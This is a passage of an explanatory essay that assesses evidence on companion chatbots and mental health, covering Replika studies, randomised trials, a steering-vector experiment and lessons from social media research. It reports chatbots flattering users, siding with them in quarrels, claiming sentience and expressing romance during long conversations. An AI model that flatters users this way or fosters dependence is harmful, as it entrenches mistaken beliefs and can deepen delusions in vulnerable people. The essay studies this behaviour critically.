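The reasoning resembles the Granger test on the donated logs, but with observations months apart rather than messages apart. It has the same weakness, which is that something unmeasured could cause both the chatbot use and the later loneliness. A slowly developing depression, for example, might make someone turn to a chatbot in March and feel cut off from their friends by July. Folk and Dunn accounted for major life events, including breakups and house moves, but many causes of loneliness are less visible. Dropout was much lower than in the emulated trial but still considerable, with 979 people (46%) completing all four surveys. The study would understate the harm if those who grew loneliest stopped answering, and overstate it if people who had found friends lost interest in a survey about loneliness.

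### Replika users on Reddit

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Reddit posts instead of questionnaires. They found users who had written phrases such as "my Replika", referring to the companion app, and collected everything these users had posted in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika community. They compared 1,984 of these users with three other groups: people who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who didn't post about AI assistants.

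The researchers first matched the groups on their earlier activity, vocabulary and expressions of distress. They then used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among Replika users. This removes changes shared by both groups, such as everyone on Reddit becoming gloomier that year. The share of posts that software classified as showing signs of suicidal thoughts rose by 0.61 to 1.39 percentage points more among Replika users than in the comparison groups, and the share classified as showing signs of loneliness rose by 0.44 to 0.58 points more.

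In Yuan and colleagues' before-and-after figures, lonely posts barely changed among Replika users (0.03) but became less common in the three comparison groups (−0.30 to −0.47). Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from the decline in the comparison groups, although Yuan and colleagues describe the result as an increase in loneliness.

Replika may have stopped its users from improving in the same way. But the matching could also have created the gap. To resemble the Replika users, the comparison users had to have written posts that were unusually lonely for their communities. Many of them were probably having a bad year, which tends to be followed by a better one. If loneliness lasts longer in Replika users, they would improve less than the comparison users even if the app had no effect. The result for suicidal language is harder to explain this way, because such language rose among the Replika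 users (0.12) while falling in the other groups.

People may also join a Replika community because something has just gone wrong. One of the 18 users the researchers interviewed had lost a partner and gave a chatbot a personality like the partner's. In early 2023, near the start of the study period, the company removed erotic roleplay from the app, which upset many users, and some of them may have gone to Reddit for the first time to talk about it. The "before" year may include months of Replika use, because people can use the app before they first post about it. The "after" year includes posts in the Replika communities, where loneliness is a normal topic, because the researchers collected whole posting histories. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured life events could have affected the results and that the study can't establish true causality.

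### Three weeks with a companion

Yuan and colleagues also write that randomly assigning people to use a companion chatbot would be neither practical nor ethical. But in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) did this with small doses of the same app, Replika. They randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with it or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants uploaded screenshots as proof and completed their assigned activity on an average of 6.6 days a week.

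The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or reported effects on relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after the first and second weeks, but the difference was gone by the third. Dropout was modest, at 28 people, with slightly more from the word games group.

The trial is better evidence about cause than any of the surveys, but it is not very precise. With 78 people finishing in one group and 77 in the other, it had an 80% chance, by a standard calculation, of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. That is a fairly large effect, similar to what studies of psychotherapy for depression report. Replika could have made people somewhat more or less lonely without the trial detecting it.

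Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on the finding that participants who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported that it had affected their relationships more, which the researchers say may be cause for concern. But nobody assigned people to see the chatbot as humanlike, so this result is a correlation. The reported effects were also mostly good, though a person in a delusional spiral might also say that the chatbot was helping.

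The researchers sorted the 78 people in the trial's Replika group by loneliness, self-esteem, current mental health conditions and similar measures, and 31 fell into a more vulnerable cluster. Those 31 reported no greater effect on their social lives than the others did.

The trial couldn't reproduce the enthusiasm of people who donate logs. Four weeks after it ended, only 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using the chatbot, compared with 62% who had kept playing the word games. Most of these participants used Replika because they were paid to. The donors sent thousands of messages because they wanted to, so a trial that assigns ten minutes a day provides little evidence about people who choose to spend six hours. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial, but all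 981 participants were given a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one.

### Flattery assigned at random

In the donated logs, a chatbot may have agreed with a user because the user persisted. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* by randomly assigning participants to advice that either affirmed their actions or disapproved of them. Their three experiments included 2,405 people.

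In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute that Reddit users had judged to be their fault, and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight exchanges. Those who got the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point (roughly 25%) more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

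This study gives the clearest evidence of any here that a chatbot's validation can change what people believe. In the live conversations, participants also rated the sycophantic chatbot as more trustworthy and were 13% more inclined to use it again, so people may seek out the version that misleads them.

But the experiments had no neutral chatbot and no group that went without a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval. Without these comparisons, we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them humbler. If people who hadn't used a chatbot would have ended up close to the sycophantic group, the flattery had very little effect, and the critical chatbot helped people a lot.

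Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible, because the effects held after they accounted for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI. Their conclusion applies to feeling justified after a quarrel, which most people are half inclined to feel already. As with the simulated users of Chandra and colleagues, the result may not extend to beliefs that seem far-fetched at the start. The experiments also measured opinions immediately after one conversation, so they can't show whether even this milder effect would last a week.

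### A chatbot built for therapy

Trials have also found benefits. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either to a waiting list or to get access to Therabot, a chatbot developed by Dartmouth College researchers. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), symptoms of all three conditions improved more with Therabot than on the waiting list.

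A treatment can easily outperform a waiting list, because people given a new treatment expect to feel better and often do, while people on the list know they are getting nothing. Dunn and colleagues used tougher comparisons in a trial that the Association for Psychological Science describes. They randomly assigned university students to interact with a supportive chatbot, interact with another student or write in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who interacted with another student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal, though it might well have done better than a waiting list.

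Therabot's developers built it for treatment, so its results may not apply to ChatGPT. But *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* reports a trial in which some participants used ordinary ChatGPT. Their depression scores fell by 2.5 points on the PHQ-9, compared with 2.7 points for participants who used an AI therapy program. Neither drop reached the 3.3 points or so that clinicians usually regard as a noticeable improvement, and scores often fall on their own when people join a study at a low point. Still, if ChatGPT helps many mildly depressed people a little and harms a few others, a survey that averages them together could easily show no overall effect.

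*Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a report on another therapy chatbot, mentions that Heinz and colleagues recorded no adverse events. How much this means depends on how hard the researchers looked for them. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of such studies, found that the depth of their safety reporting varied considerably.

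### How a trial can miss a rare harm

A study can correctly find no average change in depression among chatbot users even if some users' chat logs accurately record serious harm. Suppose that, among 10,000 users, depression scores rise by 15 points for 20 people, fall by half a point for 600 and stay the same for the rest. The increases and decreases each total 300 points, so the average change is zero. All 20 people whose scores rose could donate their logs and be right that the chatbot had harmed them.

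A small trial would probably not include any of the 20. If each person has a probability p of serious harm, the chance that n people all escape it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases:

highest compatible risk = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

For the 183 people whom Guingrich and Graziano recruited, that is about 1.6%. But half of them were playing word games, so the true limit is higher:

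| People with no cases of serious harm | Number | Highest compatible risk |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the Replika trial | 183 | 1.6% |
| Therabot users | 106 | 2.8% |
| People who finished the trial with Replika | 78 | 3.8% |
| The more vulnerable among those 78 | 31 | 9.2% |

A risk of 3.8% would be catastrophic, amounting to about 30 million people among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. The table also relies on a favourable assumption about the Replika trial, that nobody became deluded. None of the questionnaires that Guingrich and Graziano describe would have checked this.

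Showing that a chatbot raises the risk of a rare illness takes far more people still. For a trial with two equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the risk without the chatbot and p₂ the risk with it. If the chatbot doubles the risk, the formula gives:

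| Risk without the chatbot | Risk with it | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |

With 235,000 people in each group, we would expect about 24 cases without the chatbot and 47 with it. With fewer people, a doubling like this would be hard to distinguish from chance. Shorter trials need more people because fewer fall ill in three weeks than in a year. At the earlier working figure of 25 first episodes of psychosis per 100,000 people a year, a year-long trial would need about 94,000 people per group to detect a doubling, and a 21-day trial would need about 1.6 million. Cohort studies need similarly large numbers of people, far more than the 3,109 in the emulated trial.

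A short trial can also miss harms that develop slowly. The man Østergaard described became ill over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use, so a three-week trial would have ended while he still appeared well.

Researchers would need only 2,300 people per group if they recruited only those with a 1% risk of becoming psychotic during the trial. But a flattering chatbot would be most dangerous for these people, and trials often leave them out. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* cites a pilot study in a psychiatric hospital that excluded patients who were actively psychotic. Researchers who did enrol people at high risk would have to step in at the first sign of a delusion, and so prevent the outcome they were trying to count. Cheng and colleagues could randomise flattery because they studied quarrels, where being wrongly convinced that you were right does limited damage.

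## Do donated logs show that more use does more harm?

When nobody can ethically run an experiment, a dose-response relationship is often the next best evidence of a cause. Epidemiologists blamed cigarettes for lung cancer partly because the heaviest smokers had the highest rates of it. Ten of the 19 logs that Moore and colleagues analysed contain more than 10,000 messages, but that alone does not show that heavier chatbot use does more harm, or that people would be safer if they used chatbots less.

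### Hours, messages and intensity

A chatbot user's dose is harder to count than a smoker's because it could mean hours spent, messages exchanged, or the intensity of something the chatbot does, such as flattering the user or declaring love. These measures can differ greatly for the same person. Ten minutes with a chatbot that claims to be in love may do more harm than three hours with one that is fixing a spreadsheet. A daily time limit meant to prevent harm would reduce the hours but not the intensity of the flattery.

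Donated logs are most reliable for counting messages. The heaviest user in the Stanford study exchanged 121,415 messages over 583 days, or about 208 a day, while another exchanged 5,677 over 882 days, or about six a day. The lower average doesn't rule out harm, because that user could have asked occasional questions for two years and then had a fortnight of heavy, harmful use. Hours of use are harder to recover, because a forty-minute gap between two messages looks the same whether the user was reading the reply or making dinner. Measuring intensity depends on coding, which is prone to error.

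Surveys can combine the three in one measure. The "intensity" scale that Zhang and colleagues used with Character.AI users averages seven questions, only one of which asks about time per day. Others ask how many chatbots the person would confide in, whether they are proud of using them, and whether they would be sorry to lose them. Someone who chats for ten minutes and loves it could score higher than someone who chats for three hours out of boredom. The finding that more intensive users reported higher well-being therefore doesn't show that people who spent more time chatting did.

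### Romance and long conversations

The claim about dose that readers are most likely to take from the Stanford logs is that romance goes with long conversations. After a message in which either side expresses romantic interest, the conversation lasts more than twice as long, on average, as it does after other messages. After a chatbot claims to be sentient, it lasts more than 50% longer. (Moore and colleagues write "more than 50% as long", but their estimate is positive, so they evidently mean longer.)

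These figures come from a regression with one row for every message:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message has the code, 0 if not) + β₂ × (share of the conversation completed) + error

The logarithm turns differences into ratios, which suits conversations that range from a handful of messages to 5,067. If β₁ is 0.7, for example, messages with the code have about twice as many messages after them, because e^0.7 is about 2. The β₂ term accounts for a message's position, since a message near the start of a conversation has more messages after it than one near the end.

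The researchers also clustered the standard errors by participant, because 121,415 messages from one user are not 121,415 independent pieces of evidence. Clustering widens the margin of error to allow for this, but it may not widen it enough when there are only 19 users and their message counts differ so much.

The regression controls for each message's relative position in its conversation. At the halfway point, for example, as many messages remain as have already been sent. So if romantic messages have twice as many messages after them as other messages at the same relative position, they also have about twice as many before them. The regression therefore shows that romance occurs in long conversations, but it doesn't show that romance prolongs them.

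Romance can appear to prolong conversations even when their length doesn't depend on what the chatbot writes. For example, one conversation might be 40 messages about a recipe, while another might be 400 messages long and turn romantic after the hundredth. Halfway through, the first has 20 messages left and the second has 200, so romance appears to multiply the remaining length by ten. A fairer test would take only conversations that reached 100 messages and check whether those that had turned romantic by then lasted longer than the rest.

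Even that test could mislead, because an absorbed user may both talk for longer and bring up romance. Moore and colleagues estimate that a chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within three messages of the user doing so. Users therefore had some control over how much romantic talk they received. Loneliness could also lead people both to bring up romance and to talk for longer. In Folk and Dunn's panel study, as described by the Association for Psychological Science, people who felt isolated later used chatbots more for company, and people who used chatbots more for company later felt more isolated.

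Moore and colleagues acknowledge in their abstract that these topics could either promote heavy engagement or result from it. In their conclusion, they omit the second possibility and state that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations". Their regression cannot support that claim.

The outcome in the equation is also conversation length, not harm. The study has no measure of how badly each person was affected, so it can't show that longer conversations did more damage. A novelist could spend a thousand messages on a love scene without being harmed. The length of a conversation also isn't a good guide to total use. Of the 14 users with more than one conversation, 12 had their longest one in the first half of their history, and they may later have written just as much in shorter chats.

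### Two users with half the messages

A regression with one row per message gives most of the weight to the people who wrote the most. The two heaviest users supply 48% of the messages in the Stanford logs, while the five who each donated a single conversation together supply less than 1%.

Averaging across users instead of pooling all messages can change a result a lot. The chatbots expressed romantic interest in 9.1% of their messages when averaged across users, but in about 21% when all of their roughly 210,000 messages are pooled, because some of the heaviest users had some of the most romantic chats. Clustering doesn't correct for this because it changes the margin of error, not the estimate.

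If one user writes a great deal and treats the chatbot as a lover, and the others do neither, a regression that pools all users will link romance with longer conversations even if romance doesn't affect how long anyone talks. The researchers could check for this by comparing each user's romantic conversations only with that user's other conversations.

### How many ordinary users are heavy users?

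Suppose a chatbot harms 100 people in a million, and 60 of the 100 are heavy users. Whether this is evidence against heavy use depends on how many of the million are heavy users.

Suppose 100 of a million users come to harm, and 60 of those 100 are heavy users. If heavy users are 5% of all users, 60 of 50,000 heavy users come to harm, compared with 40 of the other 950,000, and the risk ratio is 28.5. If heavy users are 60% of all users, both groups have the same risk.

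| Heavy users among all users | Harmed per 100,000 heavy users | Harmed per 100,000 others | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 120 | 4.2 | 28.5 |
| 20% | 30 | 5 | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 6.7 | 2.25 |
| 60% | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 75% | 8 | 16 | 0.5 |

With h for the share of harmed people who are heavy users and p for the share of all users who are, the calculation is:

risk ratio = h × (1 − p) ÷ [p × (1 − h)]

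Donated logs can at best provide an estimate of h. To find p, researchers need the distribution of use among everyone, measured the same way. Sending 10,000 messages over three years is lighter use than sending 10,000 since opening an account in the spring. Companies have these usage figures and could publish them without revealing anyone's conversations. OpenAI's report on teenagers gave one such figure, the share who use ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break, but a donated PDF without timestamps can't be compared with it.

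The estimate of h, the share of harmed users who are heavy users, is also uncertain, because heavy users may be more willing or less willing to donate than light users. If harmed heavy users were 3.5 times as likely to donate as harmed light users, a true share of 30% would appear as 60% in the donated logs. If heavy users also made up 5% of all users, a true risk ratio of about 8 would appear as 28.5.

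Even the direction of this bias is hard to establish. In the supplement to their Character.AI study, Zhang and colleagues write that people who donated chats had higher interaction intensity than people who didn't. But in their table, each extra point on the intensity scale is associated with about 43% lower odds of donating. The table's caption agrees with the table, so the sentence is probably wrong. These participants were answering a paid survey, though, and people who donate because a chatbot harmed them may behave differently.

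A risk ratio of 28.5 would be hard to dismiss, but it would not prove that heavy use causes the harm, because mania can also cause heavy use by keeping people typing all night. To rule out that explanation, someone other than the user has to set how much each person uses the chatbot.

### What participants chose for themselves

In a four-week trial, Fang and colleagues, whose team included OpenAI researchers, randomly assigned 981 people to nine conditions but left other choices to the participants. The conditions combined three ways of talking to the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (open-ended, non-personal or personal). The researchers measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

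In the latest version of their paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

Researchers randomly assigned the engaging voice, but participants chose how long to talk, so only the comparison between conditions is randomised. Suppose two participants start the trial equally lonely, and one splits up with a partner in the second week. That person may talk to the chatbot every night and end the month lonelier than the other, but might have been just as lonely without it. Adjusting for loneliness at the start wouldn't remove the difference, because they started the same.

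Part of the link with use may also come from how some outcomes are defined. Someone who depends on a chatbot emotionally will want to talk to it, so we would expect heavier users to score higher on dependence whether the use or the dependence came first. The loneliness result is more interesting because it doesn't have this problem.

The null result makes large effects of voice unlikely, but the trial could have missed smaller ones. With about 327 people for each way of talking, it had an 80% chance, by a standard calculation, of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations between any two of these groups. The trial also provides no randomised evidence about the effect of hours of use, because the researchers didn't assign some people to talk for longer than others.

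### Five strengths of warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues randomised a dose, but the dose was how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user, not how much time the user spent with it. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a "steering vector", a fixed set of numbers they could add to those lists to make the model seek a relationship, for example by joking, claiming feelings, or talking about itself. Subtracting the vector made the model cold and formal.

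The researchers used five settings, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), on Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. At 0, the model behaved normally. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated how relationship-seeking the chatbot was, and their ratings rose in a roughly straight line with the setting.

Instructing the chatbot to be warm would have been a less reliable way to control its warmth than steering, because users can talk a chatbot out of following an instruction. In simulations where users asked the chatbot to change its manner halfway through, chatbots following instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale, while steered ones shifted by less than 0.25. Participants in this trial had much less control over their chatbot's warmth than the people who donated logs, who could coax theirs into romance.

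The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, and 1,996 of them had at least one conversation, with about 400 people at each setting. They talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks between April and June 2025. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. The table compares people who got either warm setting with people who got either cold one. The first five rows use scales from 0 to 100.

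| Outcome | Warm minus cold | As warmth increases |
|---|---|---|
| Found the chatbot engaging | +7.4 | Rises, then falls |
| Felt sad when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Rises, then falls |
| Felt that the chatbot understood them | +10.3 | Rises, then falls |
| Expected to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Rises, then falls |
| Believed that AI is conscious | +4.9 | Rises steadily |
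| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) | No clear effect |
| Social health | 0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) | No clear effect |

Engagement and attachment were highest at +0.5. The warmest chatbot put people off somewhat, perhaps because it claimed experiences that a machine couldn't have had. So attachment doesn't always increase with warmth. But Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 sits at about +0.28, and on this curve, making such a model slightly warmer would increase attachment.

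The vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% to 88.6% as the vector's setting went from −1.5 to +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. Some of the effects that Kirk and colleagues attribute to relationship-seeking may therefore come from flattery. This matters for chatbot design, since a kind chatbot that disagrees with its users might not have the same effects.

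The warm chatbots' advantage in engagement shrank over the month, from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. End-of-week sadness rose, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues classified 23.0% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, which they regard as a sign of dependency. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people who got a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and call this the "number needed to harm". But this "harm" is a pattern in questionnaire answers, and in the same trial warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health.

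The topic of conversation did have a small effect. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with worse emotional health than people who discussed policy (−0.06 standard deviations, −0.11 to −0.01). But they ended up no worse than a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one session with the chatbot, while the people who discussed policy did better than that group. The difference between the two topics therefore doesn't necessarily mean that talking about their problems hurt people.

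The study comes closest to testing the amount of use when it compares a month of sessions with one session. But the researchers ran the two groups as separate studies and didn't randomly assign people to them. Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial did randomise use, but only in small amounts.

### From a sad Friday to a psychosis

Kirk and colleagues gave participants a "Report Harm" button that ended the conversation and alerted the researchers, and participants pressed it only for technical problems. But somebody who is enjoying a delusion has no reason to press it. About 800 people got a warm chatbot, so even if none of them was seriously harmed, the true risk could be as high as about 0.4%.

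The result on consciousness is more relevant to the donated logs, because their users so often treated the chatbot as sentient. A month with a warm chatbot strengthened people's belief that AI is conscious, while a single session had no significant effect. This is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can change such a belief. But the shift was about 5 points out of 100, and most participants still thought that AI was not conscious. A shift that small is far from the conviction that would lead someone to try to rescue ChatGPT from its creator.

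A tiny average effect could still matter at the extremes. Suppose that emotional health follows a bell curve and that people more than three standard deviations below the average, about 135 in 100,000, are in crisis. The trial's confidence interval is compatible with warm chatbots lowering everyone's emotional health by 0.05 standard deviations. That would raise the number in crisis to about 159 in 100,000, an increase of 18%. This assumes that a crisis is the far end of the same scale as everyday mood, which may be roughly true of suicidal despair but probably not of mania.

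The average curve may also be wrong for some individuals. If extreme warmth lowers attachment by two points in 95 people out of 100 and raises it by 20 points in the other five, the average falls by 0.9 points. Researchers would then see attachment fall at the highest dose, even though it rose sharply in the five people most at risk of becoming dependent.

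## What does research on social media teach about this kind of evidence?

Most kinds of evidence about chatbots have an older counterpart in the disputes about social media, and critics have had years to find its weak points. The disputes about Instagram, Facebook and YouTube have produced large trials, leaked company research and, in March 2026, a jury verdict.

### One girl's Instagram posts

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. The inquest, a coroner's public investigation of her death, examined records of her Instagram and Pinterest use and concluded in September 2022. In her last six months she had saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts, of which 2,100 (13%, or 11 to 12 a day) concerned depression, self-harm or suicide, according to *Molly's Inquest*, a day-by-day account by the Molly Rose Foundation, the charity named after her. Gizmodo reports that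 her Pinterest account held hundreds of images related to self-harm, and that Pinterest had sent her emails with titles like "10 depression pins you might like".

The coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that Molly died from self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content". He thought it likely that this material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". Good Law Project's *No child should be given access to that type of content* (2022) explains that he declined to record a suicide because he did not consider that conclusion safe. Yet the official entry for his later report, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Molly Russell* (2022), has "Suicide" as one of its two categories, so a count of suicides based on that index would include her death.

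"More than minimal" is a low threshold. Walker did not have to find that Molly would have lived if she had never seen the posts, and an inquest in England cannot decide whether a company is legally liable. No one compared her account with those of other depressed 14-year-olds who survived. If 13% of the posts in their accounts were also about depression and self-harm, her figure would be better evidence of what depressed teenagers look at than of why she died.

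The record also mixes Molly's own choices with material the platforms selected for her. She chose which posts to save, but Walker found that the algorithms sometimes led to "binge periods" of material, some of which Molly had not asked for, The Independent reports. Her likes show what she looked at, but not what she thought about it. She wrote about her worsening depression on a separate, secret Twitter account, which BBC's *In her own words* describes.

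Walker acted on the evidence he had. Coroners in England can issue a "prevention of future deaths" report when they see a risk to others, and the recipients have 56 days to respond. *Molly Russell coroner calls on social media companies to take action* (2022), by the family's law firm, Leigh Day, lists his suggestions, which included age verification and separate platforms for adults and children. One person's record was enough to justify asking companies for changes, even though it could not show how many other children were at risk. Donated chat logs can be used in the same way.

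### Regretted videos and ordinary viewers

The closest precedent for the donated logs is RegretsReporter, a Mozilla browser extension that volunteers used to flag YouTube videos they wished they had not watched. Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* covers 3,362 reports made between July 2020 and May 2021, on subjects from Covid misinformation to disturbing cartoons aimed at children. Mozilla says the reports came from only 1,662 of the extension's 37,380 users, or about 4%.

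Mozilla's main finding was that 71% of the reports concerned videos that YouTube had recommended, and it concluded that "the algorithm is the problem". But a YouTube executive had said in 2018 that recommendations accounted for more than 70% of viewing time. If that was also true of the volunteers, we would expect a figure of roughly 71% even if recommended videos were no worse than any others. The match may be partly luck, since viewing time isn't the same as the number of videos watched. Still, we can't interpret the 71%, or the invented figure of 16 in 20 donors whose beliefs a chatbot validated, without the corresponding figure for the videos or chats that nobody complained about.

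Mozilla had a better number, which compares two rates. Volunteers were 40% more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for. But people who search for a video already want it, so even a very good recommendation system would probably lead to more reports than a search box.

In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2021) studied ordinary viewers, using the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. They found that viewers of far-right videos were a small and stable share of the people who watched news on YouTube. They found no evidence that recommendations systematically led people to such videos, and those who watched them tended to visit similar material elsewhere on the web.

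For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tracked the YouTube viewing of 1,181 people in the second half of 2020, a period that overlaps with the data from Mozilla's volunteers. People who already scored high on racial and gender resentment did most of the viewing of extremist channels. They typically subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites, and YouTube rarely recommended these channels to people who didn't subscribe. About 0.6% of the participants, or roughly seven people, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels.

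These studies don't refute Mozilla's volunteers, who mostly complained about things other than radicalization, such as violent cartoons. But many people had believed, largely because of individual stories, that YouTube turned users into extremists, and the panels made that look much less likely as a general pattern. They could not rule it out for a few people, since even an expensive panel may include only seven of the users who matter most.

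Browsing records can't separate the effect of a viewer's taste from the effect of recommendations, because YouTube bases its recommendations on what the viewer has already watched. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Hosseinmardi and colleagues used automated accounts (bots) to separate the two. Several bots watched the same first part of a real person's viewing history, so that YouTube had the same information about each. One bot then continued with the videos the person had actually chosen, while the others followed YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules. The difference between what the first bot and the others watched estimates how much the person's own choices mattered.

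On average, the bots that followed the recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real viewers had picked, and the gap was widest for the most partisan viewers. At least by then, viewers' own choices contributed more to their partisan viewing than the algorithm did.

That result applies to YouTube after it changed its recommendations in 2019. Researchers can no longer send bots through the 2016 system, so the experiment can't show whether earlier viewers were right to blame it. The problem is worse for chatbots because OpenAI has already replaced GPT-4o, the model used in most of the donated messages. A finding that today's ChatGPT discourages delusions would not show that the version the donors used did the same.

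### Counting hours and choosing an analysis

Most research on social media and mental health has relied on people's own estimates of how much they use it, which are often inaccurate. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) combined 106 comparisons between self-reported and recorded use in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use*. The correlation was only 0.38, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Questionnaires about "problematic" use matched the recorded amounts even less well.

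Errors like these can hide a real effect. If people's mistakes are unrelated to their mood, the correlation a survey finds is the true one multiplied by 0.38:

observed correlation = true correlation × 0.38 = −0.20 × 0.38 ≈ −0.08

If the true correlation between use and well-being were −0.20, use would account for 4% of the variation in well-being, but in the survey it would appear to account for about 0.6%. However, the errors in reported use may well be related to mood. If unhappy people tend to overestimate their use, a survey could show a link where none exists.

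A complete chat log records how much its donor used the chatbot, so researchers don't have to rely on the donor's memory, but donated logs provide no such record for a comparison group. Comparing a donor's exact count of 200 messages a day with what ordinary users remember in a survey would be a mistake, because some of the difference would come from the two ways of counting.

Researchers with the same data can also reach different answers. For *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski used data on 355,358 American and British adolescents from three large surveys. Researchers using such data have to choose which questions represent well-being, which represent technology use and which other factors to adjust for. In one survey, Orben and Przybylski counted more than 600 million defensible combinations of these choices.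 They ran many of them and looked at the whole range of results, a method called specification curve analysis. Technology use was associated with lower well-being, but it accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation, and eating potatoes regularly had nearly as negative an association.

In *Underestimating digital media harm* (2020), the psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt, with two colleagues, objected that the analysis combined social media with television and games, and boys with girls. They also objected that it adjusted for things that could be part of the harm. If social media damages a girl's relationship with her parents and this makes her depressed, adjusting for that relationship removes some of the effect. When Twenge, Haidt and others reanalysed the surveys in 2022, looking only at social media and mental health among girls, they found typical associations of −0.11 to −0.24,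 or about 1% to 6% of the variation in mental health.

Both sides were describing correlations, so neither result shows that social media causes depression. They disagreed partly because social media use can explain little of the variation in depression and still go with a fairly large difference in risk. Suppose that 20% of teenagers are heavy users and 10% of all teenagers are depressed. If use accounts for 0.4% of the variation in who is depressed, then about 13.8% of heavy users are depressed, compared with 9.1% of the others. In this example, "at most 0.4%" and "52% more likely to be depressed" describe the same finding, although the first sounds trivial and the second sounds alarming.

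Researchers also have many choices to make when they analyze donated logs. For example, the share of chatbot messages expressing romantic interest more than doubles if researchers pool the messages instead of averaging across users. Moore and colleagues had to choose cutoffs for the annotator's scores and decide which codes count as sycophancy. Their choices were reasonable, but nobody has yet tested which of their results hold under the alternatives.

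### Quitting for a month

Researchers can pay adults to stop using social media, though they can't ethically assign teenagers to use it heavily. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 Facebook users and asked how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. They then randomly chose whom to pay from the 61% who would accept less than $102. Allcott and other colleagues ran two much larger trials with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, before the 2020 US election, and published the results in 2025 as *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*.

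| Platform | Participants quit for | Comparison group quit for | Improvement in well-being or mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 4 weeks | Not at all | 0.09 standard deviations |
| Facebook, 2020 | 6 weeks | 1 week | 0.060 standard deviations |
| Instagram, 2020 | 6 weeks | 1 week | 0.041 standard deviations |

An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the range to about the 52nd percentile. Allcott and colleagues estimated that the larger effect in 2018 was still 25% to 40% of what psychological therapies typically achieve, and quitting costs nothing and frees up an hour a day. However, the participants knew they had quit, and some probably expected to feel better.

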